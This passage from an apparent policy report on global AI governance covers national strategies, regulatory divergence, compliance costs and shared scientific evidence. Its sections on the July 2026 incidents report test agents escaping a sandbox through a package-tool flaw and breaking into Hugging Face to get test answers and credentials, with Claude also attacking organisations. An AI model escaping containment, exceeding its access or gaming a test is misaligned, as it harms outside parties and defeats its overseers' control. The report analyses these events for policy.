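That goes beyond the evidence. Some of the contrast must come from comparing different kinds of document, since the EU texts include a statute about certifying products and the American ones include a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. Developers also study one model and report on it in several jurisdictions, which would be hard if the object were really different in each. The narrower point is convincing, though. The EU already had a system for certifying products, and China already had one for controlling online content, and each extended its system to AI. Legal tradition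 belongs mostly with values, since these systems reflect older choices about rights and order, but it is also partly habit.

National strategies contain more direct evidence that governments' values differ. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded the goals, methods and principles in 74 national strategies. Support for research appeared in 71 and ethical use of AI in 68. The strategies differed much more on human rights, public participation, and diversity and inclusion. Nearly every government supports ethical use of AI, but they disagree about what it includes. A strategy that omits human rights may come from a country whose constitution protects them, so governments' values probably differ less than their strategies do.

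### Public opinion

Public attitudes to AI differ by region. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Trust in regulators varies even more. According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and the share in Singapore was 81%.

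Governments do not simply follow public opinion when they regulate AI. Only 16% of South Koreans are mainly concerned about AI in their lives, the lowest share in a 25-country survey by the Pew Research Center, yet South Korea has a comprehensive binding law. Americans are more concerned, but the United States has no such federal law. Distrust of government may be part of the reason, since people who want limits on AI companies may not trust the federal government to write them.

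It is also hard to tell from a survey whether nervous respondents disagree with others about the facts, because they think harm is likely, or simply mind harm more. In some countries, many respondents know little about AI. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States told Pew that they had heard a lot about it, compared with only 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Governments can also shape opinion as well as follow it. GIGA attributes the wide acceptance of state-led AI in China and the United Arab Emirates to carefully crafted official narratives.

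### Administrative capacity

Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, according to the United Nations panel. A ministry that can't test a model has to believe the developer, believe another government or guess, so two ministries may disagree about a risk that neither has examined. Lack of expertise also limits the choice of rules, since a government gains little from a law it can't enforce.

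Governments that do have AI testers need other countries to trust those testers. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which PBS calls CAISSI, had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Foreign officials may now suspect that the centre's findings serve American interests, even if its tests are sound.

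### National stories about AI

Several scholars look for the causes of divergence in the stories that governments tell about AI. In *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach compared the setting, main characters and plot of the accounts in 81 official documents that the United States, China and the EU published between 2016 and mid-2023.

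- In the American account, the United States leads the world in AI, China threatens that lead, and the country must win the race or at least not lose it.
- In the Chinese account, AI is a historic opportunity for national rejuvenation, and the country will become a global AI superpower by 2030.
- The EU describes itself as one leader among several, with trustworthy AI as its trademark.

The three scholars conclude that material interests alone do not explain the competition, because governments also want the status of being an AI leader. Status is also an interest, but only one country can be first, and no compromise over chips or markets changes that.

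*How national narratives drive AI policy* (Yang, Luengo Palomino et al., 2026) traces the divergence to older stories about a people's identity and the proper role of government in technology. In an essay on transnational AI law, Boine argues that choosing a narrative is a form of governance, because it determines what lawmakers think they need to regulate. The Lowy Institute contrasts a Western habit of describing AI as a risk, as in the EU's AI Act, with the very different emphasis of China's founding AI strategy.

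These national stories probably explain how governments talk about AI better than they explain what governments require. In the analysis that Spill republished, Antoine and Chalmers warn that strategies are "not fixed expressions of national identity". It is unclear how much the stories shape policy and how much governments use them to justify it. A government that has decided to subsidise its chip industry will naturally describe AI as a race. The stories also change more slowly than the rules. American leadership was the theme of documents from before mid-2023 and is still the theme in 2026, but federal policy on testing has reversed twice in between.

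### The American changes of course

In 2023 the Biden administration ordered AI companies to run safety tests and share the results with the government before releasing new models. Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term and issued a replacement three days later that effectively ended the requirement, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The change is hard to attribute to new evidence, since nobody had shown that the models were safer than Biden's officials had feared. But the election had brought in a president with different priorities and different allies in the industry.

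In December 2025, the administration was still seeking a "minimally burdensome" national framework that would override stricter state laws, according to *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*.

The evidence changed in spring 2026, after Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company called it too dangerous to release to the public. Platformer names Mythos as the reason for the administration's change of mind, and The Week's *AI* lists it first among three reasons. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, writes that Mythos partly inspired the draft that Trump had declined to sign in May. According to a second-hand account from the Al Habtoor Research Centre, Vice President JD Vance told technology executives that such models could let attackers cripple small banks,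 hospitals and water plants faster than local governments could respond.

The administration's stated values hardly changed. In the June order, Trump still speaks of "global AI dominance" and rejects burdensome regulation, but adds that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". This is a fairly clear case of new evidence changing the policy of a government that had been hostile to oversight, though only on one risk. The hacking demonstration revealed a threat to banks and power grids, which the administration already wanted to protect, so it could act without adopting anyone else's priorities.

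Trump rejected an executive order in May and signed a very similar one twelve days later. No new finding explains the change, and interests and persuasion inside the White House are more likely causes. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute also saw a personal motive. He said in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic". His reading fits the June export controls on two of the company's models, but it fits the executive order less well because the order covers every developer.

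### The European delay

Neither new evidence nor less concern about harm explains why the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software. If lawmakers had learned that this software did less harm than they had feared, they would have had reason to take it off the high-risk list, but they only moved the deadline. They also still cared about harm, since the same law added two new bans.

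The official reason was that standards and national authorities were not ready. That is a factual claim about the EU's administrative capacity, not about the danger of the software. It also can't explain the law's permanent changes, such as the narrower definition of a safety component.

Economic interests are the most likely explanation for the permanent changes. GIGA noted that the EU was already signalling a move towards deregulation at the Paris summit in February 2025, seventeen months before the amending law took effect. Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, a set of think-tank proposals, recommends simplifying EU digital rules partly to answer concerns about competitiveness, and calls that reform politically achievable. These sources show that the economic argument was available to lawmakers, but not that it persuaded them.

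American pressure could also have played a part. Boine describes the Trump administration's threats against European institutions. But the administration would have had most reason to attack the EU's rules on frontier models, which apply mainly to American companies, and those rules became enforceable on schedule in August 2026.

### Geopolitics and domestic politics

Scholars disagree about which causes matter most. GIGA puts the most weight on geopolitics, arguing that many states now place AI sovereignty and market dominance above rules based on human rights. Federica Marconi of Italy's Institute of International Affairs agrees, describing standard-setting as a powerful instrument of competition between states in the CIVICUS interview *Powerful states view AI governance as a tool*.

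Others look for explanations inside countries. Guo and Zhang argue that rivalry alone is not a sufficient explanation and point to institutions. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* refers to political traditions and what societies expect of government. The hosts of Lawfare's podcast discuss a split among Trump's supporters, between Republicans close to Silicon Valley and populists. Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), which analysed 1,041 documents from nine international bodies, argue that a focus on the United States and China, whose contest they don't deny, hides the many countries that are building AI governance around domestic solutions to common problems.

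Domestic politics explains the timing and strictness of safety rules better than rivalry with China does. That rivalry has been strong throughout, so it can't by itself explain why Washington dropped safety testing in 2025 and then asked for early access to models in 2026. It better explains export controls on chips and the competing alliances over supply.

Most decisions reflect both geopolitics and domestic politics. GIGA's study, which stresses geopolitics, attributes Japan's move away from stricter regulation to a growing awareness of AI's risks and of the limits of current safety tests, Trump's changes to American policy, and the global race for AI. It also cites the governing party's loss of its parliamentary majority in October 2024, which made major legislation harder to pass.

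### How much better evidence could change

Better evidence can narrow only the factual part of these disagreements, and the size of that part is uncertain. Mythos changed American policy within months, but only on cyberattacks. New evidence about harm seems to have played almost no role in the EU's delay. To estimate how much of the disagreement is factual in general, researchers would need to know which rules governments would choose if they agreed on the risks. Public statements are a poor guide, because a government that wants to protect a company has good reason to say it doubts the science.

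## What does fragmentation cost, and does it bring benefits?

Some disagreements between governments would remain no matter how much evidence they had, so it matters how much harm these disagreements do. AI agents have caused damage outside their developers' home countries, and companies have held products back from some markets, though not always because of AI rules. It is much less clear that companies move to escape strict rules, or that governments compete by weakening theirs. Having different rules in different countries also has benefits, mainly because no government yet knows which rules work.

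### Duplicated compliance

A company that sells in several jurisdictions has to find out what each one requires and prove its compliance to each separately. Fritz and Giardini, who oversee the Digital Policy Alert, a Swiss-based database of digital regulation, compared 11 comprehensive AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph. They found that governments that endorse the same principles turn them into different duties. China devoted over 30 percent of its requirements to fairness, while the EU devoted 15 percent to fairness and over 40 percent to accountability. Even where both regulate discrimination, paperwork written for one regulator would be of little use to the other, because China requires providers of recommendation algorithms to prevent price discrimination, while the EU bans social scoring and requires developers of high-risk systems to guard against biased training data.

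A single security breach can trigger several reporting duties. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, lists the European deadlines that can follow an attack by an AI agent. If the attack exposes personal data, the victim has 72 hours to tell the data-protection authority. If the victim also falls under the EU's cybersecurity directive, it must submit an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The model's developer may also have to report to the EU's AI Office. But all of these duties come from EU law, so some duplication would remain even if every country adopted the EU's rules.

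The burden is heaviest for small firms because much of the cost is fixed. Suppose, hypothetically, that learning one more rulebook and documenting compliance costs $200,000. That is 10 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $2 million and 0.01 percent for one that earns $2 billion. Computing thresholds exempt most small firms from the strictest rules for frontier models. The problem is more serious for rules on uses of AI, such as hiring software, which many small companies make. Universities can also be affected. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the EU's law can bind researchers in the United States when their work falls outside its research exceptions.

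This mechanism is convincing, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Fritz and Giardini write that compliance costs hurt small firms disproportionately, but they don't estimate those costs. The cost of fragmentation is only the part of a company's compliance bill that exists because the rules differ, since the company would still have to pay for tests and documents under a single world rulebook.

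### Withheld products and companies that move

When the extra work costs more than a market is worth, a company may launch late or stay away. Fritz and Giardini give examples from around 2024. Meta delayed its AI tools in the EU, OpenAI left China, and Apple removed generative AI apps from its Chinese store and withheld its own AI features from Europe.

These events are weaker evidence about diverging AI rules than they appear. Apple held back in Europe because of competition law. OpenAI's exit from China may have had as much to do with US-China rivalry as with regulatory paperwork. Companies that are late for their own reasons also have an incentive to blame regulators. Some delays are intended. If a government requires a safety test before release, the delay is due to fragmentation only when the test repeats one the developer has already passed elsewhere.

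Fragmentation probably hurts people in small markets most, since a company loses little by skipping those markets. Schive and Banin warn in *Why frontier technology governance is essential in an increasingly fragmented world* that diverging rules could lock out innovators in emerging markets, but they offer no data.

Regulatory arbitrage is a different response, in which a company moves its work to a place with lighter rules while still serving the same customers. There is little evidence of it in AI. Fritz and Giardini's examples all concern companies leaving a market, not moving their laboratories. The EU's rules give developers little reason to move, because they apply to any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based.

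A developer could also avoid some duties without relocating, by keeping its most capable model in-house. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the Act applies to models placed on the EU market, and that its reach over models a company only uses internally is less certain. The developer may also run an in-house model with fewer safeguards.

### The race to weaken rules

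Governments might also weaken their rules to attract business from one another, until all have lighter rules than any of them wanted. To see when this would happen, suppose two countries host rival AI developers, and each chooses a strict rule or a light one. A strict rule in either country prevents harm worth 2 points to each country, because the harm would have crossed the border. If only one country is strict, it loses some business to the other. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the rule's other costs.

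| Choices | If the business that moves is worth 3 | If the business that moves is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 4 each | 4 each |
| One strict, one light | Strict country −1, light country 5 | Strict country 1, light country 3 |
| Both light | 0 each | 0 each |

When the business is worth 3, each country does better with a light rule whatever the other does. It gets 5 rather than 4 if the other is strict, and 0 rather than −1 if the other is light. Both therefore choose light rules and get 0, although each would have got 4 if both had been strict. When the business is worth only 1, each country does better with a strict rule. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the other is strict, and 1 rather than 0 if the other is light, so neither has a reason to weaken its rule.

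The race therefore happens only if the business a country would lose by keeping its rule is worth more than the harm the rule prevents there. The loss is small for a country with no frontier developer, or for one whose rule applies to everyone who sells in its market. In practice, the decision also depends on officials' estimate of the harm prevented, which may be wrong. If the business is worth 1 point and the rule prevents 2 points of harm, but officials estimate only 0.5, they will weaken a rule they would have kept with better information. Better evidence could stop that race, but it would not stop the one in the middle column, where both governments already know the facts.

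Chatham House, a British think tank, describes something like this race. It writes that industry pressure, a desire for growth and fear of an American backlash have moved the EU away from safety and towards competitiveness. A new British government promised AI regulation but has focused on attracting American investment. Earlier, France and Germany, citing competitiveness, successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for foundation models.

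That is fair evidence that governments have softened rules partly for economic reasons. It is weaker evidence of a race, in which one government's lighter rules cause the next government to loosen its own, because Chatham House doesn't show this happening. Fear of a backlash is also different from competition for business, because it would affect even a government with no AI companies. In 2026, both Brussels and Washington moved toward stricter rules on frontier models.

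### The attack on Hugging Face

The evidence is strongest for harm that crosses borders. The most prominent case is from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some safety filters and confined the models to a sandbox, a test environment with no internet access except through a tool that installs software packages.

According to HSF Kramer, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in that tool and moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently because they inferred that it held the answers to the test. They used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, and from there they collected passwords and access keys. According to LawAI, there were roughly 1,200 agents,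 700 of which took part in the attack.

OpenAI was slow to notice what the agents had done. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, the agents escaped around 9 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's staff found the evidence in their own logs the following weekend, and the company told Hugging Face on 20 July, after Hugging Face had gone to the FBI.

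Many authorities had some claim to act, but each claim had a gap.

| Authority | Basis for acting | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Hugging Face reported a break-in | Nobody had yet identified the attacker |
| California, New York and Illinois | Their laws require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" | Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury; the fourth requires deception by the model and a materially higher risk of catastrophe |
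| The EU's AI Office | Developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents and reduce systemic risks | The legal definition seems to require physical damage, and OpenAI never released the main model involved |
| Data-protection authorities in the EU and Britain | A breach of personal data | Applies only if the agents reached personal data, and the duty to report falls on the victim |
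| British prosecutors | The Computer Misuse Act, for an offence committed in Britain | The Act requires a person's knowledge and intent, and no person chose the target |

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that the American state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the attack to anyone. OpenAI did report it to the AI Office. The European Commission's guidelines treat a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident, but they do not bind companies or courts.

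The European response then moved slowly towards enforcement. By 1 August, a day before its power to impose fines took effect, the Commission was already discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic was involved because its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission sent both companies formal requests for information, including whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU.

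On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission has said publicly only that it is assessing the companies' replies (both cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The legal dispute is over whether the AI Act's exemption for research activities applies, since both companies' agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk. LawAI argues that the Act plausibly covers the whole OpenAI incident because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on public sale on 9 July, while the incident was under way. Neither argument has reached a court.

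The attack came from a badly sealed test environment, not from fragmentation. But fragmentation affected what happened afterwards, when half a dozen authorities each had a partial claim to the case and none had a clear duty to investigate how the test had gone wrong. The case is also an imperfect example of cross-border harm, because both companies are American and Arnold and Llerena describe the damage as limited.

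Other incidents crossed borders more clearly. LawAI cites a June breach of an Australian government health portal and notes that OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office. OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki, which outside researchers discovered before the company or any regulator did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The damage so far seems modest, but no Australian or German safety rule governed how an American company secured its sandbox.

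### Open-weight models and the weakest link

OpenAI could at least stop its agents once it found them. Nobody has that option with open-weight models, which makes differences between jurisdictions more dangerous.

Suppose forty governments require developers to make their models refuse requests for attack code, and one government does not. A developer in that country publishes the weights of a model that refuses nothing. Anyone in the other forty countries can download the model and run it on their own or rented machines, where the developer can't see what they do. The forty countries' safeguards still stop people who use ordinary commercial chatbots, but they no longer stop a determined attacker. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, like a sea wall that protects an island only up to the height of its lowest stretch.

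The law firm HSF Kramer writes that restricting what models can do is "academic" in practice if similarly capable models are openly available. It says an agreement to restrict them would work only if the whole industry joined it internationally.

The weakest-link argument assumes that the models are similarly capable. If the best open model is several months behind the best closed one, a safeguard on the closed model still keeps the newest abilities away from attackers for those months, and defenders can use the time to find and repair weaknesses. This temporary protection is less valuable than permanent protection but still useful. The delay helps more against cyberattacks, where defenders can fix software, than against a biological weapon, for which there may be no quick repair.

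Hugging Face's investigation shows both a cost and a benefit of fragmentation. Leading commercial AI services refused to analyse the intruder's commands because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* reports that the company turned instead to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. An attacker whom American models refuse could do the same. But here the permissive model helped the victim, and Hugging Face would have found it harder to understand the attack if every government had required the same refusals of every model. The episode does not show that GLM 5.2 could have carried out the attack itself.

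### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

A month before the Hugging Face attack, the US government had shown how far a single country's decision can reach. On 12 June, an export-control directive barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

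The US government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, which came from a report by Amazon researchers, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. The company had an obvious interest in saying so. Outsiders could not check either side's claims because the government had not published its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

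The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter telling Anthropic it no longer needed a licence to export either model. Anthropic then brought Fable 5 back gradually and said the government had cleared Mythos 5 for release to US organisations.

The practical damage is hard to judge. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of millions of people had access to the withdrawn model, but customers could switch to the company's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, or to a competitor's. The political lesson was clearer, since foreign governments and companies lost a tool overnight and could neither read the reasons for the decision nor appeal it. Even Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, had no say in whether British customers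 could keep using it.

This is only partly a cost of fragmentation. Common rules might have obliged Washington to publish its reasons or warn its allies, but the underlying cause was that a few companies under one government's control supply everybody else. A government that fears a repeat has good reason to want other suppliers, including open-weight ones. Using more suppliers reduces dependence but can make the weakest-link problem worse.

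### The case for different rules

The withdrawal is also an argument for keeping power over AI divided. If one government can remove a model worldwide by mistake, so could a global regulator, and there would be no other jurisdiction where people could keep using the model and find out whether the fear was justified.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* goes further and advises companies to stop waiting for global governance. It argues that useful rules will develop where people use AI, such as in banks that make credit decisions, laboratories that develop diagnostics and city governments that choose investments, and that those who learn to navigate the differences will shape AI's future.

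This argument is persuasive for most everyday uses of AI. A country with few radiologists may reasonably accept a diagnostic tool that makes more mistakes than a country with two experts to read every scan would tolerate. But the argument is expressly about adoption, and it does not apply to harms that reach people outside the place that made the rule. A hospital regulator could not have protected Hugging Face, for example. The largest companies are also likely to be the best able to navigate dozens of rulebooks, so anyone who worries about a few suppliers dominating the market has reason to be wary of fragmentation.

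A better argument for variety is that nobody yet knows how to regulate AI well. The Hugging Face attack was an accidental test of different rules. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in identical words, and the definition proved too narrow in all three states to cover an agent that escapes and attacks a company. The EU's definition was different but also flawed. However, the EU had guidelines that broadened it, and it received a report. California's governor has since ordered officials to recommend a broader definition that would cover such escapes. If the whole world had used California's wording, regulators might have received no report and had no working alternative to learn from.

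Uniform rules are also hard to fix. LawAI expects more efficient methods to produce models that fall below California's computing threshold but are more capable than today's best. A single legislature can change its threshold in one session, whereas changing one set by treaty would require every signatory to agree. Chatham House adds that the UN's practice of deciding by consensus tends to produce the weakest text that everyone can accept, so a single global rule could well be poor from the start.

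### Strict rules that spread through large markets

Fragmentation might partly correct itself. If a large market sets a strict rule, companies may find it cheaper to sell one compliant product everywhere than to maintain several versions. Their home governments may then copy the rule, since their companies already comply. Scholars call this the Brussels effect, after the EU's influence on matters such as privacy. The effect is strongest when the market is too valuable to leave and the product is hard to split into versions.

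In AI, safety testing and documentation meet the second condition, but labels or features that a developer can turn off in individual countries do not. The Hugging Face case fits this pattern, since an American company reported to regulators in Brussels that its agents had attacked another American company.

Chatham House writes that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI" because many of the governments expected to copy the EU have given up on hard regulation or turned to Washington and Beijing. It also notes that most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice, although it considers the code vulnerable to political pressure. So the EU seems to have changed what companies do more than what other countries legislate. Where the Brussels effect does work, it spreads a large market's mistakes as efficiently as its good ideas, and countries that had no vote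 on the rules have to live with them.

### Many linked centres

Polycentric governance is a middle course between a world regulator and a patchwork of national rules. Many authorities make their own decisions but share information and common standards. The idea is closely associated with the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation without a central authority.

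A few such links exist for AI. Singapore and the United States have published a crosswalk between their voluntary AI frameworks, so companies can see which steps in one correspond to steps in the other. Fritz and Giardini want many more of these links, and consider a universal rulebook neither realistic nor desirable. The AI Act also lets European regulators share confidential information with other countries under agreements. Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use this provision, since the AI Office may learn things about American companies that American officials do not know.

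Linked centres can't compel one another. They can share warnings about an open-weight model but can't stop a government from permitting its release. Chatham House doubts that even this limited cooperation will last, because governments increasingly disagree about what counts as credible evidence. It suggests that durable cooperation may come only after a crisis.

### Which differences do harm

The cases suggest that we can roughly tell useful variety from harmful incompatibility by asking who suffers if a rule turns out badly. If a country regulates hiring software too loosely, most of the harm falls on its own job applicants, who can vote for a different government. Allowing the release of a dangerous open-weight model harms people everywhere, most of whom have no vote in that country. Variety is much easier to defend when the harm stays mostly within the country that made the rule.

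Some differences between rules are harmful even when their effects stay within one country, because they add costs without any benefit. Regulators gain nothing by using different forms to collect the same facts about the same breach, or by setting different thresholds only because two drafting teams chose different numbers. Other differences can be informative. If one country requires a company to explain its hiring software to applicants and another requires it to submit the software to an auditor, the company bears the cost of doing both, but in a few years governments might know which approach catches more discrimination.

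Countries can learn which rules work better only if they can compare results. Suppose a country with strict rules records 50 AI incidents in a year and a country with light rules records 5. The light rules may work better, or the second country may define incidents more narrowly, or its companies may not have to report them. In a real case, the AI Office has the Hugging Face attack on file as an incident, but the attack arguably doesn't count as one under California's law.

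Governments can learn some things about their rules without comparable statistics. A single well-publicised case showed California's officials that their definition had failed, and legislators have long borrowed from one another on the basis of anecdotes. Anecdotes can reveal spectacular failures, but they are a poor way to find out whether a testing rule prevents one attack in ten or one in a thousand. To measure that, governments would need agreed definitions and comparable measurements, even if they agreed on nothing else. The argument for different rules is therefore also an argument for common evidence, though a single official test could lock in a mistake just as a single official rule could.

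## How could shared findings help governments that disagree?

Comparable measurements would help governments learn from one another's rules. Advocates of a shared evidence base think common findings could also make the policies of rival governments more compatible, even if every government keeps its right to decide. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, in which experts would assess subjects such as dangerous capabilities and the effects of regulation on innovation. In a 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Pouget and colleagues called a shared picture of reality "an important first step toward collective action".

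Shared findings could help in several ways, and each depends on different conditions.

### Pooling scarce expertise

Every government that wants to understand frontier models needs people who can follow fast-moving research, and few people can. If forty governments worked alone, they would do the same reading forty times, and most would do it badly. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that even rivals pool expertise when a project costs more than any of them can afford alone. Its examples are the International Space Station and the ITER fusion project, though it notes that ITER is nine years behind schedule.

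A review of published research is relatively easy to share because it reveals few secrets. Joint testing is harder. Bucknall and colleagues warn that testing whether a model helps with chemical or biological weapons involves national-security information that could leak to the other side. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) also singles out scientific consensus-building as a particularly promising, narrow form of cooperation, though it notes that this could duplicate work at the UN and the OECD.

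Pooling helps only if the experts can see the relevant evidence. Much of the latest data on frontier models belongs to the companies that make them, so Pouget and colleagues propose trusted intermediaries that would collect it, remove sensitive details and pass it on. Without that data, a panel would know little more about the newest models than a well-read outsider.

### Countries that cannot test models

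According to the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, 118 countries are party to none of seven international AI initiatives, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration. UNCTAD describes these countries more broadly as "absent from major AI governance discussions".

The count comes from a 2024 report by a United Nations advisory body and covers only initiatives outside the UN. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States had joined all seven initiatives. The 118 countries that had joined none included 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in its Latin American and Caribbean group, but no country in its Western group.

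The figure is also out of date, since more than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration in 2026 and every UN member could attend the Global Dialogue in Geneva. But joining an initiative doesn't give a country staff who can test a model. UNCTAD adds that technology companies have less need to cooperate with small countries than with large markets, so a ministry in a small country may get few answers if it asks a developer directly.

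A shared assessment would give a ministry more reliable evidence than the developer's own claims. Before giving nurses a chatbot, for example, a health ministry could learn what kinds of error such models make and what to ask the supplier. This works only if the findings apply locally. The United Nations panel says AI still doesn't perform strongly across languages and cultures, so a model that passes a safety test in English might fail the same test in Amharic.

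### Common terms for negotiators

In May 2026 the American and Chinese heads of state agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Loss of control is an obvious subject for such a dialogue, but CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. It explains that Chinese authors generally treat loss of control as the opposite of control, so the term's meaning depends on what each author thinks control requires.

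The two countries might promise to notify each other of loss-of-control incidents but define them differently. One might count any agent that escapes its test environment, while the other counts only agents that their operators can't shut down. The July attack on Hugging Face would require a notice under the first definition but not the second, because OpenAI could stop its agents once it had found them. One side might then accuse the other of cheating, although both had kept the promise as they understood it.

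At the Geneva dialogue, Costa Rica suggested that countries establish "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. This would consist of shared terminology, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, incident reports that work across borders, and tests in several languages. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports the idea and describes these measures as technical rather than overtly political. According to the paper, they would mainly help countries outside the US-China contest, since the UN process can't impose binding limits on either power.

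Matthias Kettemann, a law professor at the University of Innsbruck, is less hopeful. Kettemann (2026) writes in *Global AI governance essential in a divided world* that even common definitions of systemic risks become contentious in a period of rivalry. That is probably right for terms that trigger legal duties, as the EU's computing threshold does. A glossary that imposes no duties should be easier to agree on, and it would still have prevented the misunderstanding about notices.

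### Knowing what other governments know

Two governments can have the same evidence and still fail to act on it because neither knows what the other believes. For example, each may have found in secret tests that a new model helps people make a biological weapon, and each may be willing to restrict such models if the other does too. But if each thinks the other doubts the danger, each expects to act alone, so neither restricts them.

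A public assessment can remove that doubt. When António Guterres presented the UN panel's report in July, he stressed that it was going to every government and to the public on the same morning. "We can no longer say we did not know," he said in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Each government now knows that the others have the report and that they know the same about everyone else, which game theorists call common knowledge.

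*Racing to Ruin* (2026), a mathematical model of competing AI firms, suggests that beliefs about rivals matter. When firms doubt that their rivals are rational, a ruinous race may occur in every equilibrium. An equilibrium is an outcome in which no firm could do better by changing only its own plan. A firm that would stop in time if it trusted its rivals to stop may therefore keep going.

However, a government may receive a report without believing it. Governments could show that they accept a finding by approving the text, as they do for summaries of the UN's climate reports, but Pouget and colleagues note that this process usually takes five to seven years. Even a government known to accept the finding may prefer to race.

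### Making bad-faith claims costlier

If a government refuses to act because it wants to protect a national company, it will find it harder to blame scientific uncertainty once respected experts, including some from its own country, have publicly agreed on a finding. Opposition politicians, journalists and allies can then ask why it disagrees with the experts. The government may still refuse to act, but it may have to admit that it is protecting the company. Other governments can then negotiate over that interest, for instance by offering the company more time to comply.

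Shared findings help most when they are specific. A statement that AI "may pose risks" is compatible with almost any policy, but a finding that a named class of models can find and exploit flaws in common software is much harder to dismiss. Findings also help more when the experts behind them can't easily be written off as foreigners or partisans. The UN panel has two members each from the United States and China, but they serve in a personal capacity, and its report states that no member necessarily endorses every point. A government can therefore reject an inconvenient finding without contradicting anyone it appointed.

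Politicians can also misuse a panel's authority. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that exchanges led by scientists can make discussions of AI safety less political, but warns that policymakers can co-opt, reframe or even blame supposedly independent expertise. Bucknall and colleagues likewise see a danger that states could steer joint literature reviews towards their national interests.

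### Warning early

An annual assessment can miss a model that is released, spreads and is replaced between editions. The UN panel therefore plans to publish shorter thematic briefs on developments as they arise. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had similarly recommended that working groups publish preliminary drafts of special reports as soon as they approve them, and issue final versions after consulting a wider expert committee.

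A fast brief still needs a source of new information. The April 2026 warning about Mythos came from Anthropic, which had built the model. An international panel that mostly reads published research will rarely be the first to discover such a danger. But it could check a developer's warning and explain it to governments that have no testers and might otherwise dismiss it as marketing.

### When a shared estimate changes decisions

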